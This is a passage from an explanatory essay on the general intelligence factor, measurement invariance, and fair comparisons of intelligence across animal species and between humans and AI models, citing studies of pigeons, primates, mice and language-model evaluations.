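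Here *xᵢ* is the level of one ability, *aᵢ* is its growth rate and *Kᵢ* is the limit it would reach by itself, which depends on genes and environment. *Mᵢⱼ* is how much another ability *j* helps it, and the sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when *xᵢ* = *Kᵢ* + Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼ*. Suppose there are three abilities, their limits are uncorrelated and equally variable, and every *M* is 0.2. Each ability then ends up proportional to four times its own limit plus the limits of the other two, and every pair correlates at exactly 0.5. So mutualism gives the same table of correlations without a common cause.

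Process overlap theory is a more psychological version of Thomson's idea. Kovacs and Conway proposed that test questions draw on some processes that are specific to one kind of material, such as words or shapes, and on several general processes that control attention. Many tests share the general processes, but no single process is necessary for all of them. Kovacs and Conway (2019) therefore conclude that IQ is an index of specific abilities and does not reflect an underlying general one.

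The theory also differs from Thomson's in how the processes combine. A strong spatial process can make up for a weak spatial process, but not for poor control of attention. If someone has a 90% chance of managing the spatial part of a puzzle and a 50% chance of managing the attention part, the chance of solving it is 45%. Poor control of attention therefore limits performance on many tests. This would explain why *g* correlates so strongly with fluid intelligence and working memory. Conway and colleagues admit that they have not yet specified what the attention processes are.

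### Evidence that could separate them

Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations using test scores from a single occasion. *Measuring mental capacity* describes the models of Spearman and Thomson as statistically indistinguishable, although they imply radically different accounts of the brain.

The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck argued against the idea that tests correlate because they share elements. If it were true, they said, narrow tests should not have high loadings on *g*, but some do. Brain damage should also have more general effects, but it sometimes impairs one ability and leaves the rest intact. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust.

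Mutualism predicts that people who are better at one ability will later improve more at others, which researchers can test by following people over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* reported this pattern in 785 people aged 14 to 25. Those with larger vocabularies made greater gains in reasoning, and those who reasoned better made greater gains in vocabulary. A 2026 study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren reported similar effects between fluid intelligence and learning to associate things.

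Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, challenged the Chinese result. They did not have the original data, so they simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five models. Only the model from the original study showed the abilities reinforcing each other. A model with no direct effects also fitted very well. Two of these researchers had earlier made a similar criticism of the study of young people. These studies therefore do not clearly support mutualism, but the criticisms do not refute it.

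The existence of *g* is much less controversial than its cause. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* calls its existence "presently largely undisputed". Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) say *g* is a statistical description of the positive manifold, not a psychological explanation.

The dispute over why the scores correlate mostly doesn't matter for ranking humans, since the correlations exist whatever their cause. It matters more for comparing humans with animals or machines. If *g* is a single capacity, an animal or a machine might have more or less of it. If abilities correlate because they help each other develop during a human childhood, there is less reason to expect the same pattern in a machine built in a completely different way.

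### Why g cannot rank groups

Even if *g* were a single capacity, factor analysis would not show which of two groups had more of it. The analysis starts from correlations, which depend only on how far each person's scores are from the group's averages. If a school added 20 points to every pupil's mark in every subject, the averages would rise by 20, but each pupil would be as far from them as before. The correlations, the loadings and the percentage of variance would not change. Factor analysis could therefore give identical results for two groups even if one did far better on every test.

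Individual scores on the factor do not help us compare species either, because analysts normally set the average to 0 in whichever group they are studying. If they found a *g* factor among chimpanzees, the average chimpanzee would score 0, just as the average human does on the human factor. IQ works the same way, but with an average of 100. During the 20th century, people answered more and more IQ questions correctly, a trend known as the Flynn effect, which Chen puts at 5 to 25 points per generation. Test publishers kept resetting the average to 100, so the average person's IQ stayed at 100.

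The percentage of variance that *g* explains is also a poor measure of a group's intelligence. A thousand exact copies of a brilliant physicist would be a very capable group, but they would not differ in ability, so there would be no variance to explain and no *g* factor. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) point out in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* that *g* is a feature of a sample of a population and does not measure how general any individual's abilities are.

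Test designers leave out questions that everyone or no one can answer, because such questions do not reveal differences between people. A comparison of species needs some of those questions. For example, nearly all adults can follow a simple spoken story and no newt can, but that ability is too common among adults to be useful in an IQ test for them.

Putting both groups into one analysis can produce a general factor that only reflects a difference between their average scores. Suppose that two tests are uncorrelated within each of two equally large groups, that scores have a standard deviation of 10 in each group, and that one group averages 20 points higher on both tests. In the combined data the tests correlate at 0.5, only because one group did better on both. That group may have greater ability, or the tests may have suited it better. Researchers who look for *G*, the corresponding factor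 across animal species, have to deal with this problem.

### When a test measures the same thing

A test can compare two groups fairly only if it has a property called measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use William Meredith's 1993 definition: among subjects with the same level of the ability, the distribution of scores must be the same whichever group they belong to. In other words, once we know someone's ability, knowing their group should not help us to predict their score. In the simplest model,

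score = *α* + *λ* × ability + error

where *α* is the intercept, the expected score at an ability of zero, and *λ* is the loading, here the number of points that each extra unit of ability adds. If two groups have different intercepts, equally able subjects get different scores. With *λ* = 2 and an ability of 5, someone from a group with an intercept of 10 scores 20 on average, while someone from a group with an intercept of 18 scores 28. If the loadings differ, even the gaps between scores mean different things. Two extra points represent one unit of ability where *λ* is 2, but four units where *λ* is 0.5.

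Both intercepts and loadings can differ between species. A puzzle box that requires fingers gives monkeys an advantage over dogs, which raises the monkeys' intercept. A test of memory for hidden food may measure general learning in one species and a specialised memory in another, so its loading on general ability would be high in the first and close to zero in the second.

A test that loads on the general factor in humans may not do so in machines. For example, many IQ tests ask people to repeat strings of digits. People who can repeat longer strings tend to reason better too, so psychologists can use the task as partial evidence of general ability. But a programmer can write one line of code that repeats a million digits and does nothing else, so a program's perfect score on this task is no evidence that it can reason.

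Sühr and colleagues argue that the same problem could affect any human test given to a language model. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot was dead.

The clearest evidence comes from questionnaires about personality and values, which often include pairs of opposites, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". *GYROval* (2026) cites tests of 56 models on 29 questionnaires. People's scores on the opposite sets of statements correlated negatively, between −0.69 and −0.82, while the models' scores correlated positively, between 0.61 and 0.81, because a model that agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite. This response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 9–16% in people's.

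IQ questions have right answers, so a habit of agreeing would not raise a model's score in the same way. These results show that invariance can fail badly for language models, but not that it fails for every test of reasoning. Strict invariance is also hard to meet. *GYROval* notes that one widely used index of human values does not meet it across countries.

IQ scores are harder to interpret when the test-taker is an AI. An IQ of 130 means that someone scored two standard deviations above the human average. A model with that score has answered as many questions correctly as a person with an IQ of 130. Psychologists can infer more about the person, because they know how people with high scores tend to do at other things. They cannot infer the same about the model without evidence that its abilities are correlated in the same way. Training data that overlaps with the test would raise the model's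 score without raising the ability being tested, and Chen notes that researchers have already built programs just to solve IQ problems. A score may also understate a model's reasoning ability if the model has trouble reading the diagrams in a puzzle made of shapes.

Some researchers want separate IQ tests for AI that score each system against other systems. Sühr and colleagues also favour tests designed for AI, but they point out that nobody has settled which population of systems the scores should be based on. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals. Separate tests would also not show how AI compares with people, because an average AI and an average person would both have an IQ of 100.

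## Fair tests for different kinds of mind

The alternative to separate tests for people and machines is a single test that is fair to both. Researchers who compare animal species have tried for more than sixty years to make their tests fair, because an animal can fail a test for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

### Contextual variables and the null hypothesis

In 1965 the psychologist M. E. Bitterman was trying to explain why fish did poorly on a reversal task. The experimenter rewards an animal for choosing one of two options, switches the reward to the other option once the animal has learned, and then keeps switching. Some animals learn faster with each switch, but the fish did not. They might have lacked an ability, or the test might have suited them badly, perhaps because they weren't hungry enough or couldn't see the stimuli well. Bitterman used the term "contextual variables" for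 conditions like these, which affect the score but aren't part of the ability being tested. As Colombo and Scarf (2020) recount in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, he also wondered whether anyone could ever rule them all out.

The psychologist Euan Macphail took this worry much further in *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985). He proposed the null hypothesis that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence. Two species would differ qualitatively if one had a mental mechanism that the other lacked, and quantitatively if one used a shared mechanism more efficiently. Macphail thought the evidence established neither kind of difference. He suggested that the superiority of humans might come entirely from an inborn capacity for language.

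If monkeys pass a test and goldfish fail it, this reveals a difference in intelligence only if no contextual variable, such as hunger, eyesight or the apparatus, explains the failure. An experimenter can't rule out every such variable, because the list has no end. A success is much more informative, because if goldfish pass under some conditions, they evidently had the ability all along, or at least some way of doing the task. Macphail held that whenever researchers had looked systematically for a form of learning known in one non-human vertebrate, they had found it in the others too.

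The same logic makes the hypothesis very hard to refute. Zentall, in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, is sympathetic to it but concedes that it may be impossible to disprove. Contrary results that fail to refute a hypothesis lend it little support if its defenders can explain away any such result. The better evidence for Macphail is that animals that failed a test have sometimes succeeded once someone changed it, and the most instructive case involves pigeons.

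### Teaching pigeons what "same" means

In a matching task, a pigeon sees a sample picture with a picture on either side of it. Only one of the side pictures matches the sample, and the bird gets food for pecking it. With two pictures, say a circle and a line, there are only four possible displays, so the bird can memorise whether to peck left or right for each. It could also learn a separate rule for each sample, such as "if circle, choose circle". Or it could learn to choose whichever picture is the same as the sample.

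All three methods can produce a high score on the training pictures, but only the third works with new ones. Infant chimpanzees took 816 trials to reach about 85% correct and stayed at that level in their first 24 trials with new pictures. Pigeons mostly failed with new pictures. In one experiment, pigeons trained with red and green did fairly well with yellow and blue. But pigeons treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, so they may not have responded to yellow and blue as new colours.

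Wright's *Learning Strategies in Matching to Sample* describes two experiments in which pigeons matched cartoons of a duck, an apple and some grapes. Wright divided the birds into groups that had to peck the sample 0, 1, 10 or 20 times before choosing. When he tested them with new cartoons, the birds that pecked once or not at all were guessing. In the second experiment, the birds that pecked ten times scored 66% with new cartoons and 78% with familiar ones. Those that pecked 20 times scored about 80% with both.

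The number of pecks mattered, which most people would not expect. Wright's explanation is that pigeons prefer to memorise the whole display as a single pattern, and that pecking the sample many times makes them notice it as a separate thing. When he turned the duck upside down, birds that had memorised the displays dropped to chance, while those that had learned the concept had no trouble. More pecking did not always help, since two birds that had to peck 40 times scored only 70% and 66% with new cartoons.

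Colombo's own group then found that 20 pecks were not enough. Their pigeons had trained with two pictures instead of three, and they failed with new ones. With *n* pictures there are *n* possible samples, *n* − 1 pictures that don't match and two ways to arrange the choices, so the number of displays is

2*n*(*n* − 1)

Two pictures give four displays to memorise, and three give 12. When the group trained other pigeons with three pictures and 20 pecks, those birds transferred very well.

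The number of displays can't be the whole explanation, because Wright's successful birds trained on only six of their 12 displays. The effect of pecking is not fully established either, because a 2008 experiment with a similar design found no systematic difference between one peck and 20. Wright and his colleagues also taught some pigeons the concept by training them with 152 pictures, which allow 45,904 displays. These birds needed about 360 daily sessions, compared with 25 for birds trained with two pictures, but they then scored 80% on both old and new pictures. The birds trained with two pictures had learned their task just as well, but were close to guessing on new ones.

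According to Colombo and Scarf, pigeons tested with the right set-up fail the same tests as monkeys. Both species transfer what they have learned to a new colour paired with a new shape, but not to two new shapes. This is better evidence of a shared ability than equal success would be, because animals that use different methods are less likely to make the same mistakes.

### Needing more help

Colombo and Scarf describe similar cases in other tasks. For example, pigeons that had learned to go from picture A to picture B seemed unable to go from B to A until experimenters made sure that each picture had appeared both first and second in training. Colombo and Scarf conclude that there are no qualitative differences in intelligence between non-human vertebrates.

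One objection is that needing more help is itself a difference. Monkeys learn to match new pictures after training with two pictures and one response, while pigeons need three pictures and 20 pecks. Colombo and Scarf accept this objection and give up the quantitative half of Macphail's hypothesis. In their view, the main difference in intelligence between species is how much experimenters have to adjust the contextual variables. They regard applying knowledge in new situations as the hallmark of intelligence, and an animal that can use what it has learned only under special conditions is less flexible.

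This is a sensible position, but the amount of help an animal needs also depends on who designed the test. Pigeons can memorise at least 320 photographs, and Wright thinks they are biased towards memorising, not unable to learn concepts. If a test had been designed around pigeons' habits, the monkeys might have needed the adjustments instead.

Researchers can reduce this problem by giving several species the same series of training sets and recording how each one improves. *Corvids Outperform Pigeons and Primates in Learning a Basic Concept* reports that magpies fully learned to tell "same" from "different" with a set of 128 pictures, matching rhesus and capuchin monkeys and outperforming pigeons. *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2016) reports that nutcrackers, which belong to the crow family like magpies, had partly learned the concept after only eight pictures,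 while monkeys and pigeons had not. Such learning curves give much more information than a pass or a fail, and these do not place primates as a group above birds.

### Checking that a failure is real

Thomas's 1987 reply to Macphail, *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, suggested keeping the apparatus, stimuli and reward the same while making the task harder. If an animal passes the easy version and fails the hard one, it can't be failing because it sees poorly or isn't hungry. Thomas had given rats 300 five-trial problems in which they had to pick the odd object out. They did better than chance on the second trial of a new problem but never on the first, so they quickly learned which object earned food but didn't use the idea of oddness to find it.

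Thomas also reported that a journal had rejected this study, and that negative results were generally hard to publish. If failures go unpublished, the literature will make species look more alike than they are, which favours the null hypothesis.

Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, recommend a similar check, a baseline task that the animal should pass if the method suits it. New Caledonian crows did poorly at a task in which a person moves food between hiding places, but after practice at following human hands they did about as well as great apes. Bastos and Taylor nevertheless reject Macphail's hypothesis that contextual variables explain the differences between species. They argue that if it were true, scores would differ most between distant relatives, whose senses and habits are least alike. But great apes, crows and parrots can all work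 out where an object has gone when someone moves it inside a closed container, while several other mammals can follow the object only when they see it move.

These checks make it much less likely that an animal failed because of poor eyesight or lack of interest, but they would not have prevented a wrong conclusion about the pigeons. Wright's one-peck birds were hungry, saw the pictures and did well on the training displays, but they failed with new pictures in the same apparatus. By Thomas's standard, that failure would have counted as a genuine lack of the concept.

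Experience of being tested matters too. In *Monkeys perform as well as apes and humans* (2013), Schmitt, Kröger and colleagues rewarded primates for choosing the larger of two cubes, starting with a 30% difference in volume. All the baboons failed. They had never taken part in an experiment, so Schmitt and colleagues started them again with one cube more than twice as big as the other, and five of the nine learned the task. Four of those then tried a harder version, in which they saw the cubes one after the other. The smallest difference they could detect averaged 12.5%, compared with 30% when they had seen both cubes together, presumably because they had practised.

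The monkeys, apes and humans that passed did not differ significantly from one another, though the groups were small. All eight gorillas failed, and they did not get the easier start. The eight humans all passed, but the experimenters had told them to choose the larger cube, a rule the other primates had to discover for themselves.

### The right answer by another route

A subject can also pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to reveal. The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse who became famous in Germany in 1904 for answering questions by tapping his hoof. He seemed to do arithmetic, read clocks and recognise composers, even without his trainer, and an official investigation found his abilities genuine.

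In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed if the questioner did not know the answer, or if Hans could not see the questioner's face. The horse stopped tapping when he saw slight changes in the questioner's expression. Pfungst gave these cues even when he tried not to. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* and points out that reading faces is much more useful to a horse than arithmetic.

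Psychologists already had a rule that might have made them more suspicious of Hans. In 1894 Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote that nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. This became known as Morgan's canon, and the lower explanation can be surprisingly successful. Suppose an animal learns from separate pairs that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats E. It then sees B and D together for the first time and chooses B. This looks like logical reasoning, and chimpanzees, monkeys, rats and pigeons all do it. But Colombo and Scarf describe a model in which the animal makes no such inference:

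1. A third of the time, it treats the new pair as B and C, so it chooses B.
2. A third of the time, it treats the pair as C and D. It has learned to avoid D, so it again chooses B.
3. A third of the time, it treats the pair as B and D, which it has never seen before, and guesses.

The animal therefore chooses B with probability 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6, or 83%, which is close to how often real animals choose it.

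The canon is a weak guide when two explanations fit equally well. Colombo and Scarf note that some models based on reward and some based on awareness of uncertainty are mathematically identical, so the canon would be the only reason to prefer one over the other. The canon also assumes that mental faculties can be ranked from lower to higher, but whether they can is part of what a comparison of species is supposed to find out. Pfungst discovered what Hans was doing through experiments, not by applying the canon. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober on avoiding such biases: "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

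### Ayumu's memory

The chimpanzee Ayumu seemed to beat humans on a memory test. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa briefly showed chimpanzees and university students five numerals scattered across a touchscreen. White squares then covered the numerals, and the subject had to touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and the students both got about 80% of trials right. At 210 milliseconds the students fell to about 40%, while Ayumu stayed near 80%.

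But Ayumu had practised extensively and the students had not. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that two people who practised the task matched Ayumu's accuracy at 210 milliseconds. In 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson also found that people could do as well with enough practice. The original result is therefore poor evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than humans. Equal practice is also hard to define, because people bring a lifetime's experience of numerals and Ayumu learned them in a laboratory.

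### The same errors with AI

Cognitive scientists often follow the linguist Noam Chomsky in distinguishing "competence", an underlying ability, from performance. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between humans and machines should respect this distinction and be "species-fair". For example, researchers could put people under the same constraints as a machine, or vice versa.

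*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common unfairness in which people get instructions and practice trials, while a language model has to answer without examples. Andrew Lampinen studied a case involving sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. Earlier work had suggested that people handled these sentences more reliably than language models did, but the people had received instructions and extensive training. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with examples, they did better than the people had.

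A model can also fail because it can't give its answer in the required form. A model that has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions may answer a question badly even though it assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong one. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* argues that researchers neglect failures of this kind. They recognize that a student may pass by cheating or fail by panicking despite knowing the material, but with language models they look almost exclusively for undeserved success.

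Testers still have reason to check for undeserved success. A model that has trained on the test questions can do well the same way the pigeons did on their four displays, and the remedy in both cases is to change the items. In 2023 researchers reported that the language model GPT-3 matched or beat people on problems such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Mitchell and Martha Lewis rewrote these with a shuffled alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and some later models did substantially worse. Newer models have since replaced those, but they can be tested with the same method.

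Mitchell wants AI researchers to borrow more from the study of animals and babies. She made the case in a December 2025 talk, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, and a 2026 article, *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models*. She advises researchers to watch for their own tendency to see human traits in a subject, design control experiments to test other explanations of its success, and vary the test items. She also advises them to investigate how the subject gets its answers, distinguish performance from competence, study errors, and publish negative results.

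Her example is a dispute about babies. In 2007 researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 Damian Scarf and his colleagues noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill, but only when it had received help. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the infants preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The original researchers answered in 2015 that changes to the scenes might have made the climber's goal unclear. A replication across 37 laboratories in 2024 found no significant preference for the helper. The dispute has spanned 17 years. AI companies replace their models too quickly for anyone to study one for that long, but researchers could keep a good set of control experiments and repeat it on each new model.

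### A puzzle test with and without the reasons

Mitchell's group applied some of these principles when comparing people with AI in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). The study used 480 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles involve simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". People saw pictures, while the models received either pictures or tables of numbers in which each number stood for a colour.

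OpenAI's o3, a leading model in 2025, solved about 76% of the puzzles from the tables when it could run code, while people solved 73%. Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule behind each answer. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended concept, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

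If only correct answers with the intended rule count, o3's score falls to about 55%. The human score is less certain because, for about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. The human score is about 54% if none of these people had the intended rule in mind and 68% if all of them did. The fairer scoring therefore removes o3's lead and probably reverses it.

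When the puzzles were shown as pictures, accuracy instead understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 solved only 29% of the puzzles but stated the rule correctly for 40%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could find the rule and still give the wrong answer.

The stated rules seem to be reasonable evidence of how the models worked, since they matched the models' answers in more than 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked. It is less clear that a model has less ability because it missed the intended concept, since an unexpected rule can also be a good one. The pigeon researchers would have tested this by changing the pictures to see which rules still worked. People given tables of numbers might also have used odd numerical rules, but nobody has tried that yet.

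## Whether animal species fall into one order

Aristotle arranged living things by how much life and movement he thought they had. Later scholars turned this into the ladder of nature, or *scala naturae*, on which every species had a fixed rung, with humans above the other animals and God at the top. The idea persisted even after the theory of evolution, which should have replaced it. As late as 1965, the psychologist Bitterman described new forms of learning that appear as one goes up the phyletic scale.

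In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected that animal species do not fall on a single scale. Living species are the tips of branches on a family tree. Monkeys did not descend from rats, or rats from goldfish, and all three lineages have been evolving for the same length of time. Testing goldfish, then rats, then monkeys therefore reveals little about the stages through which intelligence evolved.

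The criticism is right about ancestry, but it doesn't settle whether anyone can rank living species. Zoologists can rank them by body weight without supposing that elephants are more advanced than mice. A ranking by intelligence is possible if species come out in roughly the same order on different tests. Some psychologists wanted to keep more of the ladder than such a ranking does. *Anangenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, a reply to Campbell and Hodos, defends a modified ladder made of levels of increasing complexity.

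A tree can also contain a partial order if some abilities appear only in animals that already have others. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, uses two kinds of learning as an example. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. In instrumental learning, it repeats actions that worked and drops those that didn't. A survey of invertebrates lists classical conditioning in most of the major groups, including in a nematode worm with 302 neurons. It lists instrumental learning in fewer, including bees, crabs and crickets, all of which can also be classically conditioned. A bee dominates the worm on these two abilities, although neither descends from the other.

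Godfrey-Smith is cautious about this pattern because the survey lists only what researchers have found. Nobody had reported instrumental learning in wasps or spiders, but that may only mean that nobody had tested them well. Some specialists also doubt that experiments can cleanly separate the two kinds of learning.

### One dominant factor among primates

Most of the evidence for a single order comes from primates. For *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (2011), Reader, Hager and Laland searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of primates inventing solutions to problems, learning from others, using tools, and extracting hidden or embedded food. They added published records of primates deceiving one another. This gave them five scores for each of 62 species.

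Raw counts of reports would favour the species that people watch most. Reader and colleagues therefore predicted each species' number of reports from the number of articles about it, and scored the species by how far its actual count was above or below that prediction. They also removed most events that fit two categories, such as the invention of a new way to use a tool, because counting them in both would automatically make the categories correlate.

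All ten correlations between the five scores were positive, ranging from 0.51 to 0.74. The first component accounted for 65% of the variance, compared with the 20% that five unrelated measures would give. But closely related species are not independent evidence. If two sister species both use tools and deceive each other because their common ancestor did, that is only one piece of evidence. When Reader and colleagues allowed for this by comparing how far related lineages had diverged on each behaviour, the component still accounted for 53%, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.4.

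Apes scored highest, about one and a half standard deviations above the average species. Old World monkeys, New World monkeys and prosimians (the group that includes lemurs and lorises) followed in that order, but the differences between these three averages were not significant. High scores had evolved separately in apes, macaques, baboons and capuchins. Capuchins are New World monkeys, so they are less closely related to humans than macaques, baboons and many monkeys with much lower scores are. Scores therefore did not rise steadily with closeness to humans.

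Correcting for research effort cannot remove every bias. One observer may record a baboon's behaviour as deception when another would ignore the same behaviour in a lemur. The results were much the same without the great apes, the most obvious candidates for this bias, but macaques and capuchins also have a reputation for cleverness, which may have influenced reports about them.

Laboratory experiments are less exposed to this problem. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, gathered published experiments on nine kinds of problem, such as moving food around an obstacle, remembering where food was hidden and picking the odd object out. They pooled results only if the procedures were nearly identical and the animals had similar backgrounds. This left 30 rankings, each covering some of 24 genera (groups of closely related species).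 They then fitted a model in which

performance = general level of the genus + adjustment for that kind of problem + error

If lemurs were good at memory and bad at obstacles, they would have a positive adjustment for one and a negative adjustment for the other. No adjustment differed reliably from zero. The general levels alone correctly predicted 194 of 229 pairwise rankings, or 84.7%. Burkart and colleagues' review lists this figure as variance explained, but it is the share of rankings predicted correctly, and guessing would get about half right. The figure also somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the model was fitted to the same rankings it predicted.

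Great apes outperformed every other group, with orangutans and chimpanzees doing best. Among the other groups, the only significant difference was between Old World monkeys and prosimians, and it disappeared after a correction for the number of comparisons. The apes did well on so many kinds of problem that no single contextual variable, such as hunger or a badly designed apparatus, is likely to explain their lead. However, every test depended on vision, and none involved social problems. Deaner and colleagues reject a return to the ladder of nature and accept that the apes may have several separate abilities that happened to evolve together.

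Both studies rank apes highest, but their rankings of other species match less closely. Reader and colleagues' scores account for 36% of the variance in the laboratory scores, or 23% after correcting for ancestry.

### Differences within a species and between species

The component that Reader and colleagues found is a *G* factor, because each species counts as one data point. There can be a *G* factor without a *g* factor within any of the species, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose three species take two tests and their average scores are 10 and 10, 20 and 20, and 30 and 30. If scores on the two tests are unrelated within each species, there is a *G* factor but no *g*. Now suppose the averages are 10 and 30, 20 and 20, and 30 and 10, but within each species the individuals that do well on one test also do well on the other. Then every species has a *g* factor, but there is no *G*.

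Only *G* helps to rank species. Researchers look for *g* in animals to learn whether other species have anything like human general intelligence, and because evolution could have increased, in some lineages, a capacity that varies among individuals.

The best evidence for *g* in animals comes from mice. Burkart and colleagues report that it generally explains 30–40% of the variance in scores on tests such as learning to avoid a shock, telling odours apart and finding the way through a maze. Mice with higher *g* were also better at reasoning tasks, including one where they had to work out what a new item meant by ruling out the familiar ones. In a study of 43 mice, *g* did not simply reflect fear, general activity or physical fitness, although mice that explored more tended to score higher.

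Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) extended the search for general intelligence to pigeons in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. Researchers often give pigeons tasks similar to those they give people and other primates. Fish may be different, since Aellen and colleagues (2021) reported no evidence of general intelligence in the species they tested.

Studies disagree on whether chimpanzees have a single general factor of intelligence, called *g*. In 2010 Esther Herrmann's group analysed how 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children had done on 15 tasks, and found no *g* in either group. In 2014 William Hopkins's group gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tasks from almost the same set and did find *g*. It was about 50% heritable, and the results were stable when 86 of the chimpanzees took the tests again two years later. The failure to find *g* in the children is a reason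 to doubt the first analysis or the tasks, because *g* is well established in people.

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, pooled 555 correlations between cognitive abilities in animals. The average was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), and they concluded that support for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak.

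This seems to conflict with the results for mice, but it doesn't. If *k* tests all correlate at *r*, the first component accounts for

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

of the variance. With five tests and a correlation of 0.185, that is 35%, in the middle of the usual range for mice. If 12 human tests gave a first component of 40%, their average correlation would be about 0.35. So similar percentages can hide a correlation almost twice as strong in people.

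Measurement error may explain some of the gap, because animal tests are often short and noisy. If every test had a reliability of 0.5, Spearman's correction would raise a correlation of 0.185 to 0.37. But correlations can also overstate how general an ability is. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, notes that several tasks may all depend on learning simple associations, in which case their common factor need not be general.

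### What a factor across species could mean

Burkart and colleagues argued in a 2017 review that many animals have general intelligence. In a critical commentary published with it, Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch argued that neither *g* nor *G* is evidence of this. Most random changes to a complicated system make it work worse, so a mutation that affects several mental abilities will tend to lower all of them. Individuals with more such mutations will do worse on every test, which produces a *g* factor even if each ability is a separate specialisation. *G* would need a different cause, because mutations that vary among individuals do not explain differences between species. Arden and Zietsch suggest that *G* could come from differences in brain size or the insulation of nerve fibres, or from tests that suit some species' bodies and surroundings better than others'.

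In another commentary, David Shuker and colleagues argued that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction rather than a trait of any animal's mind. They concluded that a pattern in the variance of test scores cannot show what mental processes an animal has or how those processes evolved.

The general factor often disappears when researchers analyse individuals from several species together. For example, a study of 99 animals from seven primate species on 17 tasks found neither *g* nor *G*. Michael Woodley of Menie and colleagues, who defend general intelligence, consider such results an anomaly that further analysis can resolve. They hold that general intelligence is a source of differences between species as well as between individuals. Burkart and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. One animal's score is much noisier than a species average, and the species in these studies were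 often too similar for a general difference to stand out from their specialisations.

Supporters of *G* can also point to a 2014 analysis of much the same records that Reader and colleagues used. It found that the behaviours most closely tied to *G* differed most between species and had evolved fastest, as one would expect if natural selection had acted on general intelligence. Arden and Zietsch reply that selection can act only on real traits, and a factor may not correspond to one.

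Great apes do better on most of the tests whatever the reason, so the dispute over causes matters little for the ranking itself, as with human test scores. The dispute matters more for extending the ranking to crows or octopuses, whose abilities may not be correlated in the same way.

### One set of tests, from children to lemurs

Meta-analyses combine experiments that different people designed for different purposes. In 2007 Herrmann's group tried to avoid this with the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of 16 tasks that experimenters can give to many species. Ten tasks test physical cognition (space, quantities and causes), and six test social cognition (learning from a demonstrator, communication, and understanding what others see or intend).

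The first subjects were 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. On the physical tasks, the children and chimpanzees did equally well, and both did better than the orangutans. On the social tasks, the children did better than both apes. The children therefore rank above the chimpanzees only if the comparison includes social tasks, although toddlers do not fairly represent adult humans.

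Schmitt's group then gave the battery to long-tailed macaques and olive baboons. Both did about as well as the great apes in both domains. Chimpanzees did better than the macaques only on spatial tasks and tool use.

*The lemur baseline* (Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler, 2020) added ring-tailed lemurs, ruffed lemurs and mouse lemurs to the comparison. On the physical tasks, chimpanzees did better than all three lemur species and orangutans did better than two of them, but the monkeys did not differ significantly from the lemurs. On the social tasks, the seven species did not differ significantly. If brain size and intelligence were closely linked, the gaps should have been much larger, because a chimpanzee's brain has about 230 times the volume of a mouse lemur's.

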